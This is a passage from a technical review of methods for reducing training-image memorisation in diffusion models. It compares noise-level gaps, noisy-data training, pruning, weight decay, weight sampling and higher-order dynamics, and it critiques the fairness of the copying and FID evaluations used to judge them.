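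The method's cost is clearer in a second experiment, on 1,024 greyscale CelebA portraits. Dodson and colleagues numbered the noise levels from 1 to 1,000, placed the danger zone at about 125–325, and tried nine gaps. After 100,000 iterations of ordinary training, 75% of samples were copies. This fell to 43% when they left out levels 100–200, 13% when they left out 100–275, and 9% when they left out 100–350. This time they compared 10,000 samples with 10,000 held-out portraits, and found a trade-off between FID and copying. Two narrower gaps, 150–250 and 167–275, gave the best balance. The gap that prevents the most copying is therefore not necessarily the best, and someone with a small dataset would need held-out images to choose one.

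### Training more at high noise

Vu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Control in Diffusion Models from Denoising-Centric Perspective*, change how often each noise level appears in training. They argue that when all levels are equally common, the low-noise ones dominate learning because their inputs contain more information about the original image. They therefore draw the level from a bell curve, which the user sets by choosing the interval that should contain its middle half. An interval of 700 to 1,000, for example, gives a mean of 850 and a standard deviation of 222. The method mixes in some uniform sampling so that every level still appears.

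Vu and colleagues started from networks already trained on pictures of Pokémon or flowers, or on heartbeat recordings, and trained them for 30 more epochs. For the pictures, the average distance between generated and training images fell as the mean moved towards higher noise (correlation −0.74). They conclude that the method reduces memorisation and matches the training distribution better.

The distance measurements do not support the conclusion about memorisation. Smaller distances to the training set might even be a sign of more copying, and an average over the whole set is a poor test of copying anyway. If pixel values vary independently, a copy is about 1.4 times as far from the other training images as a plain average image is, so blurring the samples would also lower the average distance. The method may still reduce copying, since it moves training away from levels like those that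 Dodson and colleagues found dangerous for portraits, but showing this would require a nearest-neighbour test.

### Training on noisy data at high noise levels

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, let the network see clean images only at low noise. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off noise level $\sigma_n$.
2. Make one noisy version $\tilde y$ of each training image at that level, and keep it for the whole of training.
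3. Below the cut-off, train on the clean images as usual.
4. Above it, add more noise to $\tilde y$ to reach level $\sigma$, and train the network to recover $\tilde y$ instead of the clean image.

The last step still trains a denoiser for clean images, because the best guess of $\tilde y$ from the noisier image $x$ is a weighted average of $x$ and the best guess of the clean image. Converted to noise levels, the loss is

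$$\left\|\left(1-\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\right)D(x;\sigma)+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,x-\tilde y\right\|^2 .$$

With a cut-off of 1 and a noise level of 2, the weights are 3/4 on the network's prediction and 1/4 on its input. Making only one noisy version is important because a network trained on 100 of them could average them and reduce the noise tenfold.

Shah and colleagues expect the method to reduce copying because random noise is hard to memorise. They also argue that memorisation is less useful at high noise. If a dataset has only one picture of a rare kind of object, a model may need to memorise that picture to represent the kind. Enough noise makes rare and common kinds overlap, so the model can learn about the rare kind from other images.

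They trained models on small subsets of CIFAR-10, FFHQ (a set of face photographs) and ImageNet. Their copying test compares features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The table uses their strictest threshold for each dataset, intended to detect exact copies:

| Dataset | Images | Copies, ordinary | Copies, noisy data | FID, ordinary | FID, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
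| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43.4% | 26.3% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Faces | 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Faces | 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Faces | 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25.9% | 5.5% | 50.2 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 40.7 | 39.9 |

These results are good because copying fell without a meaningful loss of quality. Shah and colleagues tuned the cut-off for this comparison. The benefit mostly disappears by 3,000 images, where the ordinary models seldom copied anyway. The results are also less reassuring under a looser threshold. On 300 CIFAR-10 images, 45% of the new method's samples then count as possible copies, down from 79%.

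Training on noisy data at every noise level reduces copying more than the combined method does, but it produces worse images. With 300 faces, it reduced copies to 10.6% but raised FID to 27.9. The combined method keeps fine detail because it also trains on clean images.

The mechanism is less certain than the results, for two reasons. First, a network that fitted both parts of the training exactly would still memorise. The sampler would first reach one of the stored noisy images, and the low-noise denoiser would then usually restore the original. Second, the algorithm draws equally from clean and noisy images, which changes how often each noise level appears in training. Some of the benefit might therefore come from less training at the noise levels where copying forms, as with Dodson and colleagues' gap. Ordinary training with the same mix of noise levels would test this.

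The method doesn't address copying caused by captions. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, the method lowered the average similarity between generated images and their nearest training images only from 0.378 to 0.373. An existing method aimed at captions lowered similarity to 0.208 but raised FID from 18.2 to 21.4. Combining the two methods gave a similarity of 0.192 and an FID of 20.7.

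### Pruning and weight decay

Ye et al. try to make the network less able to represent the memorising optimum. Their theory gives network sizes that are large enough to represent this optimum and the true score, but it does not prove that smaller networks could not do so. The size given for the true score also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. The theory therefore supports using smaller networks but does not predict how small they should be.

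Their *pruning* method removes the attention heads that contribute least at low noise, then trains the remaining network a little more. They tested it on a transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing 20% of the heads. *Precision* is the share of samples that look like real images, and *recall* is the share of real images that the samples cover:

| Model | Copies | FID | Precision | Recall |
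|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 15.5 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Guided pruning | 68.6% | 15.1 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Random pruning | 66.9% | 17.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Removing carefully chosen heads reduced copying only slightly, and removing heads at random reduced it slightly more. Choosing the heads carefully seems to protect quality and variety instead. More than two thirds of the samples were still copies.

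*Weight decay* penalises large weights during training, which limits how steep the network's output can be. Ye et al. tested it on synthetic Gaussian clusters. With 3,200 examples and light weight decay, the model copied heavily and had a poor average log-likelihood, while a suitable amount of weight decay prevented copying and improved the likelihood. With 10,000 examples, copying was less likely and strong weight decay only did harm. The right setting therefore depends on the amount of data, and the setting for photographs can't be inferred from results on synthetic clusters.

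### Sampling new weights after training

*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that randomly changes the weights of a model that already copies its training data, then generates samples from the altered models. The changes are larger in directions where the training loss is flat and smaller where it is steep. A straight step can still end at weights that work badly, so the method follows a path that bends away from rising loss.

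They first tried this on a flow matching model trained on two points, at −1.5 and 1.5, from a distribution with a cluster around each. Changing the weights reduced copying whichever threshold they used. Straight steps reduced it more than curved paths, but produced samples that matched the true distribution less well, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The evidence for images is much weaker. Gegenfurtner and colleagues changed only the first layer of a diffusion model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and judged the results by eye. Moving the weights in a flat direction left the images almost unchanged, while moving them in the steepest direction turned three different noise images into the same deer. They also acknowledge that their generated images often look like training images with noise added. A nearest-neighbour test could wrongly count such images as new.

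### Adding velocity and acceleration

Sterling and colleagues change the diffusion process, using *higher-order Langevin dynamics*. They treat the image as a position and give it a velocity and, in the third-order version, an acceleration. They add noise only to the last of these variables. During sampling, the score changes the acceleration, which changes the velocity, which changes the image. This smooths out sudden changes in the score before they reach the image.

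Sterling and colleagues prove that this smoothing occurs, and argue that the extra random variables also make the memorising optimum harder to learn. A further result, which relies on several approximations, suggests that the process does not collapse onto the training data. In principle, though, running any such process backwards with its exact score returns its starting distribution, which here is the training set. So the method can make copying harder to learn, but a network that fitted the exact score would still copy.

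Higher-order diffusion models, which add extra variables, copied less than an ordinary diffusion model when trained on greyscale CelebA and CIFAR-10 images. For four sizes of the CelebA training set, copying began later and stayed lower as the order increased, while FID remained similar. After two million steps on 2,048 portraits, most of the ordinary model's displayed samples closely resembled training images, but most of the third-order model's did not. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar but noisier. The extra variables require slightly more memory, and image quality starts to decline above fourth order.

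### Removing duplicates and augmenting the data

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a detector on copied samples from a model trained with deliberate duplicates. The training set contained all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images plus 50 extra copies of each of 100 images. Each repeated image made up about 1/1,100 of the total, roughly the share it would have in a dataset of 1,100 different images. Gu and colleagues' basic model mostly produced copies when trained on a dataset of about that size.

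Removing exact duplicates does almost no harm because they add no information. Near-duplicates require more judgement. Two scans of one patient may show real changes over time, but keeping both makes that patient easier to copy. If both are kept, they should at least go together in either the training set or the held-out set, because splitting them would make the held-out loss misleadingly low.

*Augmentation* adds altered versions of the training images, such as mirrored or cropped ones. This gives the network more to memorise, but a network that reaches the memorising optimum then produces altered copies as well. A test for copying must therefore compare samples with every altered version. Unrealistic changes can also reduce fidelity. Mirroring a chest X-ray, for example, puts the heart on the wrong side. Ye et al. list augmentation and removing duplicates among the general remedies for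 copying but do not measure the effect of either.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The reductions in copying are not directly comparable between methods, because the tests and quality measures differ:

| Method | Test for copies | Measures of quality or fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the noise levels | Nearest-neighbour ratio | FID |
| More training at high noise | None | Distances to the training data |
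| Noisy data | DINOv2 similarity | FID |
| Pruning | Nearest-neighbour ratio | FID, precision, recall |
| Weight decay | Nearest-neighbour ratio | Log-likelihood on synthetic data |
| Sampling new weights | Nearest-neighbour ratio on toy data | Divergence on toy data |
| Higher-order dynamics | Nearest-neighbour ratio | FID |

FID can miss both copying and lost variety, but none of the image experiments on these methods reports held-out likelihood. The evidence for Carré du champ flow matching is more complete, since Bamberger and colleagues measured copying, FID and held-out likelihood on the same small sets of images.

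Unequal training budgets can also distort comparisons between methods. Dodson and colleagues trained their three car models for the same number of iterations, and Sterling and colleagues tracked their models throughout training, so those comparisons are reasonably fair. In the pruning experiment, the pruned models received extra training after heads were removed, and it is unclear how the original model would have changed with the same extra training.

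Even equal training time can favour a new method if the ordinary model has already trained for too long. A fairer baseline would be the ordinary model at its best stopping point, chosen with the same care as the new method's settings. The 78.8% copying rate on cars comes from the end of training, and an earlier checkpoint might have copied much less with a similar FID. Shah and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing copying at equal quality, but they too need an early-stopped baseline to show that their method does more than early stopping would.
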